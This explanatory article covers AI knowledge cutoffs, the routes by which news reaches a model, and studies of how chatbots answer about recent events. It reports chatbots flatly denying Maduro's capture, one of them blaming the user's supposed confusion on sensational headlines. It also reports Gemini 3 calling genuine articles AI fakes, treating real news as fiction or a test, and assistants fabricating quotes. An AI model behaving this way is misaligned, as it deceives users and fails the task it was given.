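# Asking an AI about current news and politics after a gap in its knowledge, and letting it learn from them

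## What does an AI miss after its training ends, and how does new material reach it?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date. Later elections, wars and court rulings are missing from it until someone supplies information about them. People must decide whether to ask the system about events it has missed, and its developer must decide whether to let the new material change the model permanently. These decisions affect different parts of the system, although both involve it reading the news.

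A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, which are numbers, many billions of them in a large model. During training, the program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. After enough of these steps, the model can name the winner of an election without looking it up, which is what people mean when they say it "knows" who won. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so they wouldn't change even if a million people told the model about a new president.

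The context is the temporary text a model uses while it answers, including the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any pages that a search has fetched. The program computes every new token from the weights and the context together, so a fact in the context can shape a reply as strongly as a fact in the weights, but it has to be in the context each time. The context can now hold a lot of text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the product page for one of the company's Claude models, lists a limit of a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words.

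### Three cutoff dates

Developers usually give a single date for how current a model's knowledge is, but that date can mean several things. The training cutoff is the date after which no text went into the training data. The reliable cutoff, which is often earlier, is the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge fairly complete; Anthropic defines it as the date through which that knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model knows a given subject, as measured by testing.

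Anthropic states a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 for its model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the training data runs to July 2025, according to its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The data covers the five months in between thinly because people keep writing about an event for years. News agency reports come first, followed by analyses, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions in articles on other subjects. Data collected up to July 2025 therefore includes years of text about an event in 2022 but only a few weeks of text about one in June 2025, and much of that is early reporting that later accounts correct.

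Old text also survives in new collections. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Wikipedia. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then ran language models over the openings of all these versions and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions have the lowest perplexity.

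RedPajama, an open model, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, but testing dated its knowledge to mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the reason and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl made in 2023 contains pages that nobody has edited since 2016. Developers filter out repeated text, but the filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulated while the fresh copy appeared once.

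Models trained on the Pile, an older collection, were the exception. Their fit peaked sharply at March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile's makers had deliberately included three times. A version of the model trained without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Training data needs plenty of recent text, and a developer who wants a model to favor the newest version of a fact may have to repeat that version on purpose.

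These were small, open models from 2020 to 2024, and developers may since have learned to weight their data better. Outsiders can rarely find out. Ai2, the non-profit laboratory behind the open OLMo models, published an account of the study called *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025). In it, Marone says the team tried the same method on closed models but could not verify the results, because nobody outside those companies can inspect the training data.

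Developers often finish training a model on a smaller, better collection of newer text, which can shift the year the model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this shift using verb tense. They gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb or a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely as the model's present year. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 first on a broad web collection and then on a curated mix. Between the two stages, the present year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

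Across 13 models, the grammar test's estimates of the training cutoff were off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. Van Adrichem and colleagues count this as a gain in accuracy, and it is one if the goal is to find when text collection ended. But part of the Wikipedia method's error reflects what Cheng and colleagues set out to find, since a model trained on text up to 2023 can still reproduce the 2019 version of a page.

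### Testing with questions about the news

A model can be familiar with a text and still fail to answer questions about it correctly. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models with questions about the news. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn them into some 8,400 candidate questions. From these they picked by hand 1,713 whose answers they judged unpredictable before the news came out, about seven for every week. One question is who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model answers every question without searching and may reply that it does not know. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agrees with the correct one. Two human checkers largely agreed with these grades (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). An algorithm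 then scans the grades in date order and marks the points where the average falls abruptly.

Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, showed two drops in its average score. It averaged 1.25 on questions about events up to February 2023, 0.93 on those from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones, 95% of which it declined to answer. The December 2024 drop fits the declared cutoff well. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the February 2023 drop may mark the end of a first round of training, with only selective additions afterwards.

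That may be right, but their own results give some reason for doubt. At least eleven models from nine different developers show their first drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. A shared web archive, or a run of harder questions from that date on, would explain the timing better. The late drops are more trustworthy because they differ from model to model.

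Even the late drops do not always match the cutoffs developers declare. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, but the test put its only drop at September 2023. When the researchers asked the model itself, it answered September 2021, so asking a model is a poor way to find its cutoff.

The models in use in late 2026 have recent stated cutoff dates. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for the company's most capable model. For some models, including Fable 5.1, Anthropic now states the same month for the training cutoff and the reliable cutoff. That may reflect better coverage of the final months, but it is the developer's own judgement, and Pęzik and colleagues' published tests predate all of these models.

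### When a finished model is switched off

Every model has a training gap, the stretch between the end of its training text and the present. A service gap arises when a developer withdraws a finished model for a time. One began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, when the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, which meant shutting out foreign nationals wherever they were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of worldwide access on 1 July.

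Fable 5 would have known no more if it had stayed available for those nineteen days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data, so the model was already more than four months behind on the day it came out, and answering questions all through June would not have changed that date. The model also doesn't wait between requests, because it runs only when one arrives. Its weights are stored numbers that stay the same whether the gap is one second or nineteen days, so it can learn of its own withdrawal only if someone tells it.

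Anthropic told Claude about the suspension in its system prompt, the instructions and notices that a developer places in the context before a conversation starts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI on his weblog, quoted the passage. It gives the dates of release, suspension and return, and states that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic also instructs the model to confirm the suspension if a user asks, which is sensible because such systems sometimes deny events newer than their training. Successor models are in a more awkward position. Fable 5.1, whose training text runs up to June 2026, could have learned about the suspension from that text but little or nothing about how it ended.

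### Five routes for the news

A notice in the system prompt is one of five ways in which news can reach a model whose training text has ended.

| Route | How long the effect lasts | Who chooses the material | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | That conversation | The user | The user |
| Notice in the system prompt | Every conversation in that product, until the developer edits the notice | The developer | Anyone, if the developer publishes the prompt |
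| Web search | That conversation | The model (by its query), the search engine (by its ranking) and whoever wrote the pages | The user, if the reply links to the pages |
| Stored memory | Every later session that loads the note, until someone deletes it | Usually the model, which writes notes as it works | Whoever can open the notes |
| Further training | As long as anyone runs that version | The developer | The developer, and outsiders only where the data are public |

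People often give a model news in their questions without noticing. Someone who asks what happens now that a bill has passed is telling the model that it passed, whether or not it did. Pasting in an article gives the model more news, and the user can see exactly what it was given.

System prompts reach far more people, but only inside the product that uses them. A company that builds its own service on Claude gets the model without the notices Anthropic writes for claude.ai. A system prompt can change a model's answers substantially without changing its weights. In a test of political answers that Anthropic (2026) describes on its Transparency Hub, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of answers with no added instructions, and in 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt tells it to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. The gap is wide, though the exact figures call for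 some caution because another Claude model graded the answers.

Web search is the only one of the five that can bring in this morning's news without anyone typing it out. OpenAI lists it among the tools GPT-6 Astra supports, and Anthropic's current models support it too. But Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can disable search, and the same model then answers only from what it learned in training.

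Stored memory means notes that a system keeps from earlier sessions and puts back into the context later. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that a persistent file of notes improved the model's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it had for an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Unlike notes about a game, a note about who leads in the polls goes out of date, and the system may reload it weeks later without the article it came from. A service gap makes this worse, since the notes age while the model is off and nobody corrects them.

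Only further training changes a model's weights. The developer can train an existing model on newer text, which is called continual pretraining, or train a new version. The developer also chooses the training data. Anthropic describes the mix for Sonnet 5.5 as public web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, all of it filtered, and possibly some user data. Customers often have no say. For example, OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, for GPT-6 Astra. It does offer snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model that behave consistently over time, but a customer who keeps using one keeps the same knowledge cutoff.

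### Asking and absorbing

Asking a model about the news means putting material into its context by any of the first four routes in the table. Letting it learn from the news means training it on that material, which also affects its conversations with people who never raised the subject. Stored memory is the context route most like training, because a wrong note can return session after session, but someone can still open the file and delete the line. There is no comparable way to delete a sentence from the weights, and new training can also make a model lose some of what it knew before.

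Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how models handle one small piece of news, the current year. When the prompt included a date, models stated the intended year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched in only 1.7% of cases. A model can therefore correctly repeat what it has just been told while the habits in its weights still reflect an earlier year. Even after light fine-tuning on examples with shifted dates, only one model in eight used grammar that matched the target year.

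A user can ask an AI about the news and provide training data for a later model in the same conversation. Anthropic's training mix may include data that users have explicitly permitted for training, although Anthropic rules out training new models on the Fable 5 business traffic it keeps for thirty days. If a user who has given that permission tells Claude about last night's election while asking about it, what they write may be used to train the next model.

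## What does a model say when it is asked about events it has missed?

A model with no information about an event can still answer fluently, and often nothing in the answer shows that the information is missing. Users and researchers have recorded five kinds of response. Some models deny that the event happened. Others invent details, or give an outdated answer as if it were current, such as naming a minister who has since resigned. A few treat the present as fiction or as a test. Some say that they have no information, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

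Models differ a good deal in how often they decline to answer instead of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4, as the previous section described, declined to answer 95% of questions about news from after its training. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of general knowledge called AA-Omniscience. When Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, failed to give the right answer on this test, 88% of the time it gave a wrong one instead of declining. The figure was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test isn't specifically about recent events, but a model that guesses about obscure facts will probably guess about missed news too.

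A model can decline to answer at the right times only if its claims about what it knows are accurate. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested this for financial backtesting, in which analysts test a trading strategy on past data and need to be sure that the model doesn't already know the outcomes. The study compared models' accuracy on dated facts with the share of those facts they claimed to know. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, did no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but claimed to know facts up to the first quarter of 2023. Two Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but got 36% to 37% right, compared with 27% for guessing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 came closer, claiming knowledge for one quarter beyond what they knew.

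Pęzik and colleagues found that models stating too early a cutoff may also invent events from long after their training ended. So a user can't infer from a confident tone or a stated cutoff that the model has any information about an event.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired magazine, asked several AI systems about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a commentary by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, quotes two replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, which is built around web search, replied that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question. It said Maduro was still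 president "as of late 2025" and suggested that any sensational claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was one of the people Barrett consulted. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, he writes that Claude and Google's system did not make this mistake. He also quotes more of ChatGPT's reply, which attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and social media. ChatGPT had invented this explanation and added it to its denial of the news.

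Wired called such answers "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. The version of ChatGPT in the test had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. Its staff put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The cutoff was probably the same on both dates, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, but ChatGPT searched only the second time.

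Searching takes time and computing power, so these products don't run a search for every question. An automated system decides whether to search based on the wording and context, and the companies do not disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so the question got fewer resources and possibly an answer from stale data. The Tow Center argues that a company that advertises live search but fails to use it on a plain question about current events has sold a defective product.

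The Tow Center is right that the cutoff alone can't explain the wrong answers, but it may have contributed to the decision not to search. If a system decides whether to search partly by how plausible a question seems, and it measures plausibility against text that ends in 2024, it is least likely to look up the most surprising true news. Perplexity's fraud flag fits that explanation, although the company didn't say what triggered it.

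The evidence is limited because the published accounts rest on a handful of questions and a chatbot's answer can change from one attempt to the next. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett's test and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. By 5 January, searches could also find far more coverage. Around then, the Indian news site Republic World (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok and reported that most answered accurately.

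Perplexity's reply shows that adding a date to an answer is not enough. The Tow Center notes that it was technically accurate to say Maduro was president as of late 2025. But the reply used this old fact to reject the user's newer one, and implied that someone had fooled the user.

### Treating the present as fiction

In the best-known case of a model refusing to accept the date, the model was not using search. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, the model replied that he was trying to trick it. He showed it articles and images from 2025, but it answered that he had made them with generative AI and listed small details in the thumbnails as supposed evidence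 that they were fake.

Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once it was on, the model looked up the date, expressed astonishment and apologised. He thought he might have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, so the exchange may not represent the product Google released.

Later accounts do concern the released product, and they are odder because the model had the right information. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit an issue of her newsletter about AI. Google shows users a summary of the reasoning the model generates before it answers. According to this summary, the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model took it to be in the future. It decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and doubted that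 GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, was a real model. The reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and no sign of this reasoning.

By February 2026 another LessWrong user was seeing the same thing with search switched on. When he asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results as resembling an "alternate reality or satire" because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. For a question about the vice president hosting a radio show from the White House, it concluded that the results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it, then decided to answer as if they were real.

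Although these answers were mostly right, the reasoning behind them can still do harm, because a model that treats a news article as fiction will check it differently. In Blair's case, the model planned to edit for flow, clarity and internal consistency, which is sensible for a story. A writer who wanted factual errors caught would have had no warning that the model was no longer looking for them.

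Nobody outside Google knows the cause, and neither of the following explanations has been properly tested. Blair suspects that Google trained the model so heavily on test questions that it came to mistake ordinary questions for tests. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the cause might be training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to take control of a model that reads it. Such training rewards a model for distrusting strange text, and recent news can look strange to a model trained on older text.

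### How much time to allow for

The evidence is better on how a model comes to assume a particular year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten different wordings to ask versions of the open model OLMo 2 what year it was. Before fine-tuning, the smaller version's answers varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers shifted all the years in those examples, the model's answer shifted by the same amount.

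The stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can also teach it to treat a particular year, taken from its training examples, as the present. People always use the model later than that, sometimes by a year or more. A model that doesn't account for this gap will underestimate how much could have happened.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that an event, such as a foreign army capturing a particular head of state, has a 0.2% chance of happening in any month. Suppose also that a user is 50 times as likely to report it if it has happened as if it hasn't. The chance that it has happened within m months is 1 − 0.998^m, which is 0.2% for one month and about 3% for fifteen months, roughly the time between the September 2024 cutoff of Wired's ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro.

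Bayes' rule gives the belief a reasonable person should hold after hearing the report. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The odds after the report are 50 times the odds before it.

- A model that allows for one month starts with odds of 0.002/0.998. Multiplying by 50 gives about 0.10, which is a belief of 0.10/1.10, or 9%.
- A model that allows for fifteen months starts with odds of 0.0296/0.9704. Multiplying by 50 gives about 1.52, which is a belief of 1.52/2.52, or 60%.

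Given the same facts and the same report, the first model would assign a low probability to the user being right, while the second would assign a probability above one half. The table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger evidence.

| Time the model allows for | A doubtful report (10 times likelier if true) | The user's report (50 times) | Several news agencies, found by search (10,000 times) |
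|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One month | 2% | 9% | 95% |
| Fifteen months | 23% | 60% | Over 99% |

Language models don't explicitly carry out this calculation, but it helps explain several of the cases. Good search results raise even the one-month model's probability to nearly 100%, so in practice searching matters more than estimating the elapsed time correctly. Even a probability of 9% would justify looking the event up, and it would be a poor basis for saying "That didn't happen".

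If a model gives zero probability to time having passed since its training, no evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The model then has to explain the evidence in some other way, for instance as forgery, which is roughly what Karpathy saw. Gemini's doubts about its own search results need a slightly different explanation. A model that assumes its surroundings are simulated would expect to find news reports whether or not the events were real. Each report then multiplies the odds that an event is real by 1, so more reports don't change those odds.

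How likely an event is in any given month also matters. In *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a blogger describes how ChatGPT eventually accepted that Sanae Takaichi had come to power in Japan but kept denying Maduro's fall. Japan changes prime ministers often, while the United States very rarely captures a foreign president. This is a single undated anecdote, however. The blogger also consulted Claude, which suggested another possible reason, that ChatGPT's training may have included more text about one subject than the other.

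### When doubt is reasonable

Developers can't solve the problem by training models to accept whatever users tell them, because people also send hoaxes and ask false-premise questions. These questions take an untrue claim for granted, such as why a court cancelled an election that went ahead. If the supposed event is more recent than the training data, the model can't determine from its weights whether the premise is true.

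Fake images circulated alongside true reports that U.S. forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined pictures that appeared to show armed guards escorting him across an airfield. The fact-checkers used a watermark detector to confirm that some of the pictures were made with Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found fabricated scenes of street celebrations with inaccurate flags and disappearing objects. A model that accepted everything it saw about Venezuela that weekend would have correctly believed that Maduro had been captured, but would also have taken the fake images as real.

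But models sometimes doubt genuine news, and their knowledge cutoff is only one reason. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models to judge from the text alone whether articles were real or fake. The articles came from a collection published by 2020, well before any of the models' cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly calling genuine articles fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment news than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

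Lai also read a sample of the wrong verdicts and found that one recurring error was to treat claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify and therefore fake. Models that deny recent news make a similar mistake when they go from "I have no record of this" to "this is false". Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news halved its errors, but the same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2, so an instruction that works on one model may not work on another.

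### Do newer models still do this?

The closest thing to a systematic test with 2026 models uses scientific references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked twelve language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to identify the fakes among 2,526 references without searching. Most were more likely to call a real paper fake if it had come out after their training cutoff. A paper that a model has never seen is a fair stand-in for an event it has missed, although references have a much more regular form than news.

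On the main set, where the real papers come mostly from 2021 to 2023, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 15% of the real papers as fake and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70%. Since most of these papers are older than the models' cutoffs, the figures mainly reflect a general tendency to suspect fakes. A strong tendency to do so puts a model at a disadvantage when it is shown something new.

Kim and colleagues added a reminder of the training cutoff to the prompt. The models then rejected fewer recent papers, but mostly because they declined to give a verdict. Their answers better reflected the limits of their knowledge, but they were no better at separating real papers from fake ones. A reminder can do little more than this for a model that has no new information.

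With access to databases of publications, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the fake references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the real papers, up from 41%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. Similarly, in the first hour after a news event, few pages about it exist and a search may return nothing relevant, so a model that treats an empty result as proof could deny that the event happened.

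Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Their recent cutoffs should make the problem milder for now. A model with a June 2026 cutoff is only a few months behind in October, so it will be right about most officeholders even if it answers as if no time has passed. That advantage shrinks each month, and many companies keep using older models in their products long after a successor comes out.

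### What developers instruct

A developer can correct a particular error by putting the fact in the system prompt. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a line saying that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Willison explained in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that without the line, the model would deny that Trump was president. Its training text covered his false claim to have won the 2020 election, so the true claim that he was president looked like the earlier false one. Anthropic removed the line from the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. That model has a reliable cutoff of January 2026 and can draw on a year of text about the second Trump presidency.

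The prompt for Opus 4.7 also gained a rule to try tools first. If a search or another tool could supply missing information, Claude should use it before asking the user, and should not leave the user to look it up. Claude should also check for a suitable tool before saying it lacks access to some kind of data. The rule addresses the failure that the Tow Center identified, at least when the user has search switched on and the model decides whether to use it.

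Claude Opus 5, released in July, has a more general rule about dates. Its system prompt, published in French in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and includes today's date, which Anthropic's software fills in. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the present. For questions such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated, and point to web search.

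Anthropic also instructs Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about later events that it can't verify without searching. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German-language page for the model released in September, repeats this rule with a cutoff of the end of June. It adds that Claude should say it doesn't know, and not guess, when it has no real basis for a name or a figure. If Fable 5.1 follows these instructions with search switched off, it should answer a question about a surprise invasion in August, real or made up, by saying that it can't tell whether the invasion happened.

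This is a sound default for a system that can't check. Under a strict reading, however, the model would treat a plausible report and an absurd one the same way, although the worked example shows that they deserve different degrees of belief. A user who mentions a famous event may also find it irritating to hear that the model can neither confirm nor deny it, though that is much better than being told the event never happened.

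### A notice about a service gap

The June suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came after Opus 5's cutoff. Without further information, Opus 5 would have had to follow the rule and neither confirm nor deny the suspension, which would have been strange because its own developer had publicly announced it.

So Anthropic made an exception and put the notice described in the previous section into the Opus 5 prompt. Willison thinks this was meant to stop Claude giving incorrect answers about the export controls. Under the notice, Claude should treat the controls like any other current political topic, giving a fair account without personal opinions, and should link to Anthropic's statement. Anthropic also warns that things may have developed since the notice was written, and has Claude look for newer information when it can search.

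The prompt for Fable 5.1 contains no such notice, although that model's cutoff falls just before Anthropic restored access. Unless Fable 5.1 searches, the general rule applies to questions about its predecessor's return. Anthropic may have judged that people had stopped asking by September, or that search would provide the answer.

Outsiders can examine these decisions because Anthropic publishes the prompts. Willison wrote in April 2026 that it was the only major AI laboratory to do so for its chat products, so there is little to compare them with. CJR reports that, according to OpenAI's public material, ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user asks, but this doesn't explain what the model should do when it hasn't searched. Users know about the date in Gemini 3's prompt from the model's own reasoning. Willison points out that even Anthropic leaves out the tool descriptions, which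 may contain further instructions on when to search.

### What a notice can and cannot fix

A notice works well for an event that the developer knows about and expects people to ask about. Anthropic could write the one on the suspension without rushing. But each notice takes up space in the context and needs someone to maintain it, so a developer can only write a few. It has to choose which events to cover, and for daily news it would have to make editorial judgments about which stories matter, as a newspaper does.

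For the first hours after an unexpected event, a model has to rely on search or on a general rule about what it can't know, because nobody can write a notice about the event in advance. OpenAI could have added a notice about Maduro's capture within hours, and Marcus suspected it did something like that, but Barrett had already asked his question by then. The next section covers how accurate a model's answers are when it does search.

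A notice also helps only if the model uses it. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its prompt when it mistook Blair's newsletter for fiction. Training makes a large difference. The 94.6% success rate that van Adrichem and colleagues measured for repeating a year given in the prompt came from a small model that had seen such a line during fine-tuning, always with the year 2023. An ordinary version without that training succeeded 50.7% of the time. Most of the target years were far from the present, so its failures don't mean that it would reject a date one year ahead. But the comparison suggests that developers should train models to use dated notices, as well as writing them.

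In the same LessWrong discussion that described Gemini's doubts in February, a commenter similarly suggested teaching models during training that they will one day be months out of date, and that search results will then look as surprising as the news would to someone who had spent those months in a cave. A model with that expectation would not need to explain surprising news as satire or a test, but it would still have to decide which reports were true.

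## How accurate are answers about the news when the model can search the web?

With web search on, the best chatbots correctly answer more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions about the day's news. They make more mistakes when they have to write their own answers. In two tests before the November 2026 US midterm elections, 12% and 14% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

### From question to cited answer

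To answer from the web, a system has to decide to search, write a query, choose among the pages it finds, reconcile them with what the model learned in training, and write a reply with links. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a model that carefully summarizes the wrong page still gives a wrong answer.

Accuracy drops most when the model fails to search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, a language model turned that day's BBC reports into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots answered them with search on, then answered the English ones again with search off. Without search, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among the five options would have scored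 20%, so the models could infer many answers from older knowledge, but far too few for someone who wants the news.

A model can also have search available and not use it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six models on questions about voting. All six could search, but some answers cited no source, and in some of these the model probably hadn't searched. Only a third of the answers without sources were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

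When a model searches the web, it can repeat a user's mistake in its query. Suzgun and colleagues took true stories and changed one detail in each to make false-premise questions. For example, the BBC had described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and they asked who the six survivors were. Four chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on these. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. They argue that the models take the user's version of events as given and then look for text that fits it. They wrote these questions to mislead and used only 100 per model, so the figures don't predict how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong, though people do mix up names and numbers when they ask about the news.

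Most of the 1,497 wrong answers on the ordinary questions (72%) came from failing to find the right page. In 39% of them, the search found nothing useful, and in another 33%, the model used a page about the right topic but with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the correct page. These shares are approximate, because the three AI models that sorted the errors all agreed on just over half of them, but the gap between 72% and 3% is too wide for that to matter much.

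The chatbots answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, against 89% to 91% for the other languages. On the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians as 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English pages that put the share at 10–12% and answered from those. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages up the search results. Because the answer key followed a single article, some of the answers marked wrong would be reasonable for a person who just wanted to know about Indian sailors.

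When a model's answer about voting rules is almost right, it often gives an outdated rule. Arizona lets voters confirm a signature that officials could not match to their records. The deadline used to be five business days after a federal election, but for 2026 it is five calendar days. Five of the six models in the ISD test gave the old deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that up-to-date pages on the subject are hard to find, since models from different companies made the same mistake. For Ohio, however, the best model gave complete answers to 83% of questions and the worst to 30%, so the better models could evidently find and use pages that the others did not.

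The model can still introduce errors when it writes the reply. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), found significant problems with the quotes in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included two quotes that appear nowhere in the cited articles and a third that Perplexity had reworded.

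Links are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was correct. In the ISD test, the two most accurate models differed widely in their links. GPT-5.5 gave the fewest, 95% of them to government sites, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave three times as many, with 38% to government sites. A long list of links is no reason to trust an answer about voting, although the absence of any links is a reason to doubt it.

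### When a remembered fact and a retrieved one conflict

In May 2025, as part of a study, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot answered that the current pope was Francis and added that he had died on 21 April 2025, though Leo XIV had already succeeded him. In the same study, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office.

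Copilot's answer probably combined what the model learned in training with what it found on a web page. For twelve years, "the current pope" meant Francis, so a model trained on text from that period gives his name a very high probability after those words. The date of his death was more recent and must have come from the page Copilot cited, the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis. A model can generate text without comparing its training with the page, so Copilot could write sentences that were each plausible but contradicted each other. A model that first generates some reasoning about the question is more likely to notice the contradiction, because its context then contains both the death and the claim that Francis is in office.

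Outdated knowledge may also have led Copilot to search for Francis by name, since it cited an article about him. A model that turns "Who is the Pope?" into a search for "Pope Francis" will mostly get pages about Francis, many of them written while he was alive.

Suzgun and colleagues counted how often a model had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This accounted for 123 of the 1,497 errors, or about 1% of all 12,600 answers. It was more common in Gemini 3 Pro, where it made up 21% of its errors, roughly 28 answers out of 2,100. The rate is likely to be higher in everyday use, because every test question stated the day's date and included the correct answer among the options, and both would make a model less likely to rely on an outdated fact.

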